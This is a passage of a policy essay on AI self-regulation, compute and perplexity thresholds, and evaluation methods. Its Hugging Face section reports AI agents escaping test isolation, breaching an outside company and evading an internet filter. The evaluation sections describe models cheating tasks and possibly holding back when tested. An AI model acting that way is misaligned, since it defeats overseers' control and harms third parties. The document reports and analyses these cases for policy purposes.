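None of these standards is for frontier models. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write harmonised standards for them. The Commission relies instead on a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which independent experts drafted with help from companies, academics and campaigners. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that they do.

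The safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. Signatories write a safety framework, which includes their own criteria for acceptable risk, and test their models against those criteria. As with ISO/IEC 42001, companies decide how much risk is acceptable, but signing commits them not to proceed if the risk is too high until they have reduced it.

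The code also covers who is responsible for risk inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the relevant commitment, which divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Banks divide responsibility similarly among the traders who take risks, the risk department that monitors them, the auditors who check both, and the board. An AI company must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work, which makes it harder to appoint a head of safety without a budget.

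Following the code doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards can provide. The code therefore protects a company less than EN 18286 protects a seller of high-risk systems. But the Commission has treated the code as a practical way to show compliance.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the company to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or order the company to withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $70 billion in turnover could be fined up to $2.1 billion.

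With these powers behind the code, a company that ignored its own criteria would risk a fine or the loss of the European market. But the Commission's strongest power concerns sale in the EU. It can't order a company to end a training run in California, and it would have difficulty regulating a model that the developer uses only internally.

### Why let industry write the rules

The strongest argument for industry-led rules is that companies know things regulators don't. The people who train a frontier model have its logs, its failed versions and months of experience with its odd behaviour. A civil servant who has never trained a large model may easily write a rule that is impossible to follow or fails to address the danger. Companies can also pay salaries that governments can't match.

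Industry can also act quickly. A company can change its safety policy in an afternoon, while the EU needed about three years to pass the AI Act and has since had to amend it. But speed is a better argument for company policies than for standards, because the committees that spent more than three years on the first European standard were largely private and included many industry experts. They were slow because they needed many people to agree, and a government agency that consulted as widely might be just as slow.

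Industry rules also cross borders more easily than laws. ISO's members include the standards bodies of the United States and China, and CEN can adopt an international standard unchanged. A company's own policy applies in all of its offices. *Making digital regulation work* (2025), a paper on European AI standards, argues that standards can also create a level playing field and lower the cost of compliance, since each company no longer has to invent its own solution.

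This shows that industry could write good rules. Whether companies follow them when doing so costs money is an empirical question, and it is easier to answer for industries that have policed themselves for longer.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a poisonous gas that killed thousands of people. The disaster badly damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's main trade association in the United States responded by adopting Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and required its members to take part. Companies agreed to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution, process safety and emergency planning. They graded their own progress and reported it to the association. During the programme's first decade, the association did not require outside checks of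 the grades or punish companies that fell short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, worked. They used data on about 3,600 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, taken from a federal database to which American factories must report their toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type. They could then compare companies that had joined the programme with companies that hadn't.

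King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to be members of the programme, and that members improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions fell across the industry in those years, so a member could truthfully tell the public that it was polluting less. Only comparing members with non-members revealed the slower progress. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

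Responsible Care may have helped the entire industry if non-members copied its codes, but this study would not detect that because it compares members with non-members. Members also tended to be larger and to have more at stake after Bhopal, which complicates the comparison. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for such differences, using data up to 2001. Their result was worse for the programme. Members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than similar plants outside it.

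But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same researchers, estimated that Responsible Care had reduced the likelihood of an accident by about 69%. The programme did well on accidents and badly on pollution, plausibly because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours and attracts less attention. A voluntary code may help a company do what is already in its interest, such as preventing explosions at its own plant, without persuading it to pay for other people's safety.

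If this is right, AI companies should be better at preventing some harms than others. A company loses a great deal if someone steals its model's weights, but much less if someone uses the model to make a weapon that nobody can trace back to the company.

The chemical association later made its programme stricter and required members to have an independent auditor certify their management systems.

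### Nuclear operators and INPO

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but it frightened the public and showed that operators had not learned from a similar fault at another plant. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year, and all of them joined.

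INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers and managers from other companies, who know what a badly run control room looks like and where people hide problems. They spend about two weeks watching and interviewing the staff. INPO gives the plant a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. It keeps the grade from the public but tells the plant's chief executive, and the chief executives of all the companies hear one another's results at an annual meeting. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how embarrassing it was to do badly in front of this audience.

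A bad grade also costs money. The companies insure their plants through a mutual insurer, which is owned by its customers. It requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets their premiums. Under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners must also help pay for a very expensive accident at any one reactor, and each could owe more than $100 million per reactor it owns. So operators have a financial reason to care about each other's safety, in addition to the fear that another accident could turn the public against nuclear power altogether.

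The other important element is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can close a plant. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then wrote a harsh report on the company's leadership, and the top executives soon left. The company had been able to ignore its peers while the plant was running, but it needed to satisfy them once the NRC had closed the plant.

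James Ellis, then INPO's president, gave figures on the industry's progress to the commission investigating the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In the early 1980s, a typical plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year and produced 63% of the electricity it could have. By 2010, a typical plant had none and produced more than 91%.

Not all of this is due to INPO. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, estimated that selling plants into competitive electricity markets and merging their owners raised operating efficiency by about 10%. Researchers also cannot compare INPO members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemicals, because every American operator belongs to INPO. The system has missed serious problems too. At the Davis-Besse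 plant in Ohio, which both INPO and the NRC had inspected, acid ate a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel before workers found it in 2002.

Even so, the arrangement differed greatly from Responsible Care because outsiders graded the plants, poor grades had consequences, and a regulator could close a plant whose owner ignored the graders.

### How AI companies have kept their promises

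Sixteen companies eventually signed the White House commitments of 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored each company against a detailed marking scheme for the eight commitments, based on what the company had made public. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

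These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company may protect its model weights carefully but say nothing about how, because the details would help attackers. Still, a promise does little to reassure the public if nobody can check whether it was kept, and careless companies get the same credit for making it as careful ones, as dirtier chemical companies did under Responsible Care.

These results come from an earlier generation of models, and nobody seems to have repeated the exercise with the same marking scheme. The nearest equivalent is the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, grades in the D range. No company did better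 than a D on its plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The institute wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, and someone who thinks the risk is smaller might grade less severely. But the wide gap between companies is harder to attribute to the institute's views, because it judged them all by the same criteria.

The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which shares some authors with the White House study, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The 2025 index used some harder questions, so the fall exaggerates the change in openness, but the scores show little sign that companies become more open over time without a legal duty.

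### If-then commitments and Anthropic's pause pledge

The 2023 commitments specified no result that would require a company to hold back a model, so several companies later made what Holden Karnofsky, in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), calls if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company would not release it without safeguards strong enough to prevent that. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set similar thresholds for risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

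This is a much better kind of promise, because the company has to think about the danger before it has a finished model and a launch date, and outsiders can see whether it kept its word. These policies have changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and said that only a small group of testers would have its full cyber capabilities, as Axios reported. Both companies released their models with restrictions.

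A harder test is whether a company will stop development when restrictions aren't enough. Anthropic's original policy included a promise to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A new policy in February 2026 dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI had already written in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

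A serious argument for this change is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless rival. The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish reports on its models' risks and a plan for improving its safeguards, which give outsiders more to examine. But the argument about rivals was also available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. It dropped the promise when competition was more intense and stopping would have been a bigger sacrifice. No law prevented this, and neither customers nor investors stopped it.

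A promise that depends on having a lead is also likely to fail at the worst time, in a close race. None of the leading companies then has a significant lead, so each may continue while it waits for the others.

### The pauses after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking skills. They were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack that breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, which OpenAI allowed to investigate, concluded in August that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They had no apparent plan to harm Hugging Face.

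The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Self-policing depends on a company noticing its own failures, and OpenAI did not notice this one until a week after the attack ended.

Nevertheless, several companies paused or delayed expensive work over the next few months, which is the best evidence so far that AI companies will stop without being ordered to.

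| Company, and when the news came out | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Outside tests of hacking skills, and the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
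| Meta, 15 September | Release of its Muse model | Not specified |
| OpenAI, by 25 September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it is confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Not specified |
| Anthropic, 30 November | First stage of training for its next model | Until January, or longer |

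OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task in internal tests, according to Reuters, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion in September, which made it a costly time to shelve a product. The company found a fault before release and acted on it, as supporters of self-policing would hope.

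But each company chose what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August and began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in another training run got around a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused again, more broadly. The first set of pauses had evidently not fixed the problem. Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the restart, though an outside examiner might have made the same mistake.

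The pauses also came after outsiders had suffered a break-in, when politicians and journalists were paying close attention. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, and the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the industry. It is hard to know whether the companies' caution came more from their safety policies or from fear of what Congress might do. If that fear was important, even these voluntary pauses were partly a response to the possibility of binding rules. A company that has fallen behind or gets less attention may feel less of this pressure.

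### When self-policing has worked

Self-policing seems to work when companies can't easily stay outside it, when outsiders examine them, and when a bad result has consequences the company cares about. INPO met all three conditions, and was also backed by a regulator that could close a plant when peers had failed to persuade its owner. Early Responsible Care met none of them, except that membership of the trade association brought pressure to join, and it did little to reduce pollution. It seems to have done much better at preventing accidents, which the companies had their own reasons to avoid.

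AI companies have some of the conditions that made INPO possible. There are only a few frontier developers, and the Hugging Face attack showed that one company's failure can lead to investigations of all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. The industry also has an association, the Frontier Model Forum, which shares safety research, but it doesn't inspect or grade its members, and membership is voluntary. Under the White House accord, each company has its own auditor. The Commission's powers over the European market are the closest equivalent to the NRC, and they have existed only since August.

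A government could supply much of what is missing by requiring every frontier developer to join an inspecting body, letting that body's grades affect insurance or the right to sell, and empowering an agency to stop a company that ignores them. Reproducing the relations between the nuclear operators would be harder. Most of them were local monopolies when they founded INPO, so a company in Pennsylvania could show one in Georgia how it ran its control room without losing customers. By contrast, a Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn things worth billions of dollars. In AI, peer reviews like INPO's would therefore need examiners who know enough to find faults but do not work for a rival developer.

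## Choosing the measurement that sets off a limit

A company, inspecting body or government with the power to stop a model needs to know when to use that power. A speed limit works because two police officers with radar guns will get almost the same reading, and because faster cars do more damage. AI does not yet have a measurement with both qualities. Training compute is fairly easy to count but only loosely related to danger. Capability evaluations are more closely related to danger, but their results depend heavily on how the examiner runs them. Perplexity, which OpenAI proposed in November 2026, measures how well a model predicts text, but companies cannot yet compare their scores reliably.

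### Training compute

The rule of thumb for training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token. About two are for making a prediction, and about four are for working out how to adjust the parameter once the computer has the right answer.

Meta published both of the numbers needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

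6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 took almost four times that much. California's law on frontier models starts at 10^26 FLOP, so it does not cover Llama 3.1, which used a little over a third of that amount. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

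A developer can cross either threshold without having to stop. In Europe, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing one. In California, the main consequence is a duty to publish safety practices and report serious incidents.

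A developer can give the number of operations a training run will use before it begins, and a regulator can check that number roughly against the hardware. If 16,000 chips each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, they need about 69 days to do 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A company that ran those chips for 69 days but claimed to have trained a much smaller model would have to explain how it used the rest of the time.

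But compute measures how much work went into a model, and developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same work. If a new training method halved the compute needed, a developer could build a model as good as Llama 3.1 with 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. A second such gain would bring an equally capable model down to 0.95 × 10^25, just under the European threshold. A compute limit therefore becomes looser over time unless somebody lowers it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing as Tenobrus, who believes that much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from gains in compute efficiency.

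Models can also improve after training by doing more work on each question. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each token it writes takes about two operations per parameter. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B writes 1,000 tokens, it uses about 8 × 10^14 operations. If it writes 100,000 tokens, it uses a hundred times as many and may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. Its training compute stays the same, so a user with enough money can get more out of a model than its developer did without crossing any training threshold.

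### Capability evaluations

A regulator worried about biological weapons wants to know whether a model can help someone make one. An examiner can give the model safe tasks of similar difficulty and record how many it completes. This measures the danger much more directly than a count of arithmetic operations does, but the model must already exist, and there are many reasonable ways to run the test.

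*Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a guide to reading the scores that companies publish, explains that a score depends on the model, its settings, the scoring method and the harness, which is the software that gives the model its task and connects it to tools. A model that can run its own code will usually do better at programming than one that must write the answer in a single attempt.

The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem each time it tries. Its chance of succeeding at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.4^5, or about 99%, and its chance of succeeding all five times is 0.6^5, or about 8%. Someone trying to break into a computer may only need to succeed once, so an examiner testing for that danger should probably use the 99% figure. The 8% figure is more useful to a hospital that needs the model to be right every time.

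GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness can change a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle environments that people can solve but in which earlier models scored close to zero. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for the model on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on one with features OpenAI designed to help the model manage its context, the text it has available as it works. A law restricting models that scored above 80% would therefore apply to Astra only if the score came from the second harness.

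Both scores are informative. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare companies fairly. But evaluators who want to know how dangerous a model can be should give it the best harness available, because criminals and foreign governments will try to do the same.

METR's measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, varied even more. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete 50% of the time. Task length is how long a skilled person needs. Researchers time people on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, fit a curve relating its success rate to task length, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

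GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated by getting credit for a task without doing it as intended, so METR had to decide how to score those runs. Suppose a model succeeds honestly in 40 of 100 runs, fails in 30 and cheats in 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (40 out of 70) if the examiner leaves out the cheated runs.

In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reported time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, ordered from the harshest treatment of cheating to the most generous. Whether a rule against models with a horizon longer than a 40-hour working week would have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol therefore depends on a scoring decision that most legislators would not know about. METR did not consider these figures robust, and had already warned in May that it had too few long tasks to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably.

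The tests themselves can also be faulty. Models train on so much text that they may have seen the questions, a problem called contamination. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) explains that the most rigorous way to measure the effect is to add test questions to a model's training data deliberately and see how much its score rises. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, because contamination had made some scores too high. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* calls the test "increasingly contaminated". The company also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had faulty checks that rejected correct answers, which made some scores too low.

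A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the conditions of an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. Its engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model could pick up similar behaviour in training without anybody intending it. During a test, the model might act more carefully than usual, or do worse than it can on a dangerous task. Examiners can make their tests look more like ordinary work, but they cannot be sure that the model won't recognise them as tests.

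A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, but one that fails may have had a poor harness or too few attempts, or may have been holding back. A law that uses an evaluation as its trigger should at least specify the harness, the number of attempts and how to treat cheating. Someone also needs the authority to replace the test when it is no longer useful.

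### Perplexity and Pachocki's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure on 22 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the examiner records the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p1 to pN, the formula is:

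perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gave the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64. The cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely tokens. A lower score is better, and a model that gave every token a probability of 1 would score 1.

OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss. The table converts OpenAI's figures to perplexity on the assumption that they are natural logarithms, the usual convention.

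| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model, not named | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further "transformative capabilities", so far unknown |

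These differences look small because they are averages over every token, including many that are easy to guess. Over a text of 1,000 tokens, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the model assigns the whole text a probability about 10^100 times higher.

Pachocki argues that benchmarks stop being useful over time, while perplexity has remained useful since the early GPT models. Perplexity also reflects better algorithms, which a count of training compute misses. It does so whether people or AI systems discovered them, which matters to Pachocki because he expects AI to speed up pretraining research. After moving to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, OpenAI began to resolve open mathematical problems one after another. He thinks a similar run of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, and that work on monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

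He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. He also wants developers to agree on how to challenge one another's safety cases, their arguments that a model is safe enough to use. Other limits would follow the first.

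Pachocki and OpenAI, in its statement of 30 November, would both use perplexity alongside other measurements, and neither gave a value for the first limit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted that Pachocki also set no starting date, and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* reported that he did not name anyone to verify that a company had reached the milestone.

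### What perplexity leaves out

Perplexity measures progress in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning and other methods to improve the model at particular tasks, which can greatly increase what it can do without lowering its perplexity. Pachocki acknowledges that this is also true of step-by-step reasoning. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores in OpenAI's own figures, despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score might therefore not have stopped GPT-5.2.

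A company could also stop pretraining just before its model reached the limit and spend the rest of its budget on reinforcement learning. The model would comply with the rule, but it might be more dangerous than one that had crossed the limit and received little further training.

A model's log-perplexity score cannot fall to zero, because some text is impossible to predict, such as the next number in a list of lottery results. Nobody knows the lowest score a model can reach. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to correspond to larger increases in intelligence as models approach that minimum. This makes it hard to space a series of limits, since reducing the score from 0.70 to 0.68 could matter much more than reducing it from 0.99 to 0.97.

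It is also hard to predict what a model will be able to do at a given score. An older objection, quoted in a discussion of *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, is that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard test. Pachocki agrees that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, but he concludes that a falling score is still a warning of new abilities. On this view, a sharp fall in perplexity is a good reason to take precautions, even if nobody can tell which abilities will appear.

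The connection between perplexity and ability may be weaker than he suggests. Thezvi accepts that scores and abilities have improved together but points out that nearly everything about AI improved over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much lower perplexity contributed. Researchers at Google DeepMind also say that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A model trained on many confident falsehoods can get a low score by predicting similar falsehoods well.

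### Comparing laboratories and checking their figures

Companies divide text into tokens in different ways, and this alone can change the score. Suppose one company's model splits the word "unbelievable" into three tokens and gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4. Another company's model treats the word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/64. Its perplexity is 64, even though both models gave the whole word the same probability.

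Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested measuring bits per byte instead. An examiner takes the base-2 logarithm of the probability a model gave the whole text, drops the minus sign, and divides by the text's length in bytes. "Unbelievable" is 12 bytes long, and a probability of 1/64 corresponds to 6 bits, so both models score 0.5.

This corrects for the tokens but not for the choice of text. OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code. A laboratory whose engineers write in a similar style would probably score better than an equally good one that trained mainly on scientific papers. For a common limit, developers would have to agree on a test text, and each would have a reason to favour material that made its own models look less advanced.

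They would also have to keep the text secret. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* recounts a 2019 finding by Carlini and colleagues that models give lower perplexity to passages they have memorised. If a test text leaks into the training data, the model will appear more capable than it is. A company might welcome this error on most tests, but here it would bring the company closer to the limit. A company that wanted to stay under the limit would be tempted to remove text like the test from its training data to make its model look weaker.

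Infocom reports that, according to TechCrunch, outsiders cannot currently verify OpenAI's figures because they come from private code. A proper check would need both the text and the probabilities that the original pretrained models assigned to it. Customers normally receive models that have been through further training, so they could not reproduce the figures even if OpenAI published the code.

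Microsoft has come closest to an outside comparison. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 base model on the same text and got a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer. This shows that one company can use another's test. But Microsoft measured its own model, so its result does not confirm that OpenAI measured its models correctly.

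The philosopher Toby Ord worries that part of the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurement, which thezvi doubts but considers possible. Thezvi also mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for the company's change of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. An examiner could settle much of this by retesting all the old models on a new text.

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, shows it next to OpenAI's, and the loss falls over time in both. The curves show that each company is improving, but not which is ahead unless both used the same text and tokens. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also thinks it has drawbacks as the basis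 for a limit, which a complete scheme would have to address.

### The government institutes' network

A neutral examiner with its own secret test could solve some of these problems, and several governments have institutes with the necessary skills. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched a network of AI safety institutes. Its founders included the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes its work better.

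The members develop testing methods and try them out together. In their first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts missing from a text it had been given. Later exercises included AI agents. Medical laboratories do something similar when they all measure the same blood sample. If their results differ, someone's method is probably at fault, and they can correct it before it affects a patient.

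This work is valuable to a drafter. The network could decide how to treat cheating in a test like METR's, or choose a standard text for measuring bits per byte. But it has no power to make a company hand over a model, set a pass mark that binds anyone, or stop a training run. Those powers belong to its members' governments and vary widely among them. The European Commission can demand access to a model under the AI Act, while America's CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. If the network found a model dangerous, it could tell the governments, but each would decide for itself what to do.

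A treaty or a set of national laws could give legal effect to the network's methods without making the network a regulator. For example, a law might apply a limit when a model reaches a given score on the network's test. The scientists would then face much more pressure, because a change in the scoring could cost a company billions of dollars. It may be easier for them to agree now, while no legal limit depends on the result.

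### An early, crude threshold or a late, exact one

A regulator gets better information about a model at each later stage, but has less time left to prevent harm. Before training starts, it can know little beyond how much compute the developer plans to use. During pretraining, it can follow the loss. It can run evaluations once the model is finished, and see how people use the model after release.

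Suppose that 20 models cross a compute threshold in a year and only one of them is dangerous. If the threshold stops all 20, it prevents the harm but also blocks 19 harmless models, some of which might have helped find new medicines. If the threshold instead requires only three weeks of tests for each model, the total delay is 60 weeks, spread across all the developers. But if the tests detect a dangerous model nine times out of ten, the dangerous one still has a 10% chance of getting through.

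Tests can also be run in stages. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes pairing cheap tests with "limit evals", the hardest and most realistic tests that examiners could run. In one, a model might have to guide an amateur through an entire safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Because this would be slow and expensive, examiners would save it for models that passed the cheap tests. They would design the cheap tests so that a model that failed them would almost certainly fail the hard one too. The method depends on models performing as well as they can on the cheap tests.

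*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes a draft bill, shared by Anthropic with members of Congress, that combines an early threshold with a very late one. Under the framework behind the bill, developers of very large models would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents if their annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. Revenue and research spending are crude measures of danger, but any accountant can check them.

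The bill sets a much higher bar for blocking a model. There must be a foreseeable, near-term risk that the model will cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The harm must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. Because nobody can measure future deaths, the judge would have to estimate them from evaluations with the problems of harness, scoring and cheating described above. The trigger may therefore be imprecise despite its exact figures, even though it comes so late.

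How much a threshold should trigger depends partly on which mistakes people can undo. A developer can resume a training run after a false alarm, though it may lose money and customers. It cannot recover a model's weights once someone has stolen them. This is a good reason to set the first threshold low and attach light duties to it, such as notifying a regulator and submitting the model for tests. A drafter who trusts the tests can make any requirement to stop training depend on their results. One who doesn't will have to require a halt at the early threshold and accept that this will sometimes stop a harmless model.

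## Deciding who must prove safety: the approval of medicines

A law on dangerous products has to settle what happens when a product is untested or its test results are unclear. It can allow the product to be sold until the government proves that it is dangerous, or keep it off the market until the maker proves that it is safe. Two disasters led the United States to switch from the first rule to the second for medicines.

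### From truthful labels to proof of safety

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 was mainly about labels. Makers had to declare ingredients such as alcohol, morphine and cocaine, but they could sell a useless or poisonous remedy if they described its contents correctly. In 1911, in a case about a supposed cancer cure, the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not forbid false claims about what a medicine could do. Congress banned such claims a year later, but only where the government could show that the seller meant to defraud people. In the 1930s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforced the Act, put together an exhibition that a reporter called "The American Chamber of Horrors". It showed harmful products that were all legal, according to the FDA's history of the period.

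In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against infections, that children could swallow easily. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on how approval rules might work for AI. The mixture killed 107 people, many of them children, according to the FDA. *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, published in The Scientist, explains that Massengill had broken the law only by calling the product an "elixir", a name reserved for medicines that contain ethanol.

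Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to send the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. But the application took effect automatically if the FDA did not object within 60 days, so the government had to find a reason to block the drug.

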